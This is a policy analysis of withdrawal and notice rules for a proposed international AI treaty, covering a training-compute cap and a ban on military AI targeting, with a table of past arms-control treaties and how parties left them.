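None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending mostly cover parties that want to leave early, and experience with these rules is mixed.

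| Treaty | How a party can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 to develop missile defences |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | No party has left, but Russia's president later admitted a violation |
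| New START (2010) | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended its participation without withdrawing |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months' notice, with no exit during an armed conflict | No party has left, and no nuclear-armed state has joined |

Even if a treaty omits the exit clause, a state can sometimes withdraw under the general law of treaties if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members.

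Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about that long. If an outsider began to build one, a member could give notice and be free to train by the time the data centre opened.

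A four-month notice period is a reasonable answer to that threat but gives little protection against another member. Once its notice expired, a country with a large data centre could exceed a cap as low as MIRI's within a day. The MIRI draft's longer notice period and its rule on giving up chips would prevent that but make governments more nervous about joining.

Five years is also a long time for a fixed cap because, as Finke accepts, algorithms would keep improving under it. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last year preparing for a burst of training.

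The weaker party might worry even more if raising the cap required everyone's consent, because the country that was ahead when the treaty began could withhold its consent to keep the others behind. Finke lists other triggers for raising the cap, such as agreement among experts or a period without serious AI incidents, but a party that wanted to prevent an increase could cause incidents itself.

A ban on military use would need different exit rules from a cap on training. Safety research might one day make the cap unnecessary, but no research result would do that for a ban on choosing targets with AI, so the ban would have to be permanent or run for a fixed period. The notice period would also work differently, because an army would already have the chips and the model and could start producing target lists on the day the ban stopped applying to it. If war broke out during the notice period,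 even four months would seem very long to a government waiting to leave.

Drafters could copy the 2017 treaty's rule that a state stays bound until the end of any war it is fighting. The ban would then apply when it mattered most, but any government that expected a war would have a strong reason not to join.

A broad exception can do more damage than a right to leave. A state that withdraws has to announce it and usually give reasons, which warns its rivals and may hurt its reputation. With an exception for "national security", a state can carry on in secret and claim that it never broke the treaty. If armies insist on some flexibility, a right to withdraw publicly after a notice period would harm the other parties less than a broad exception.
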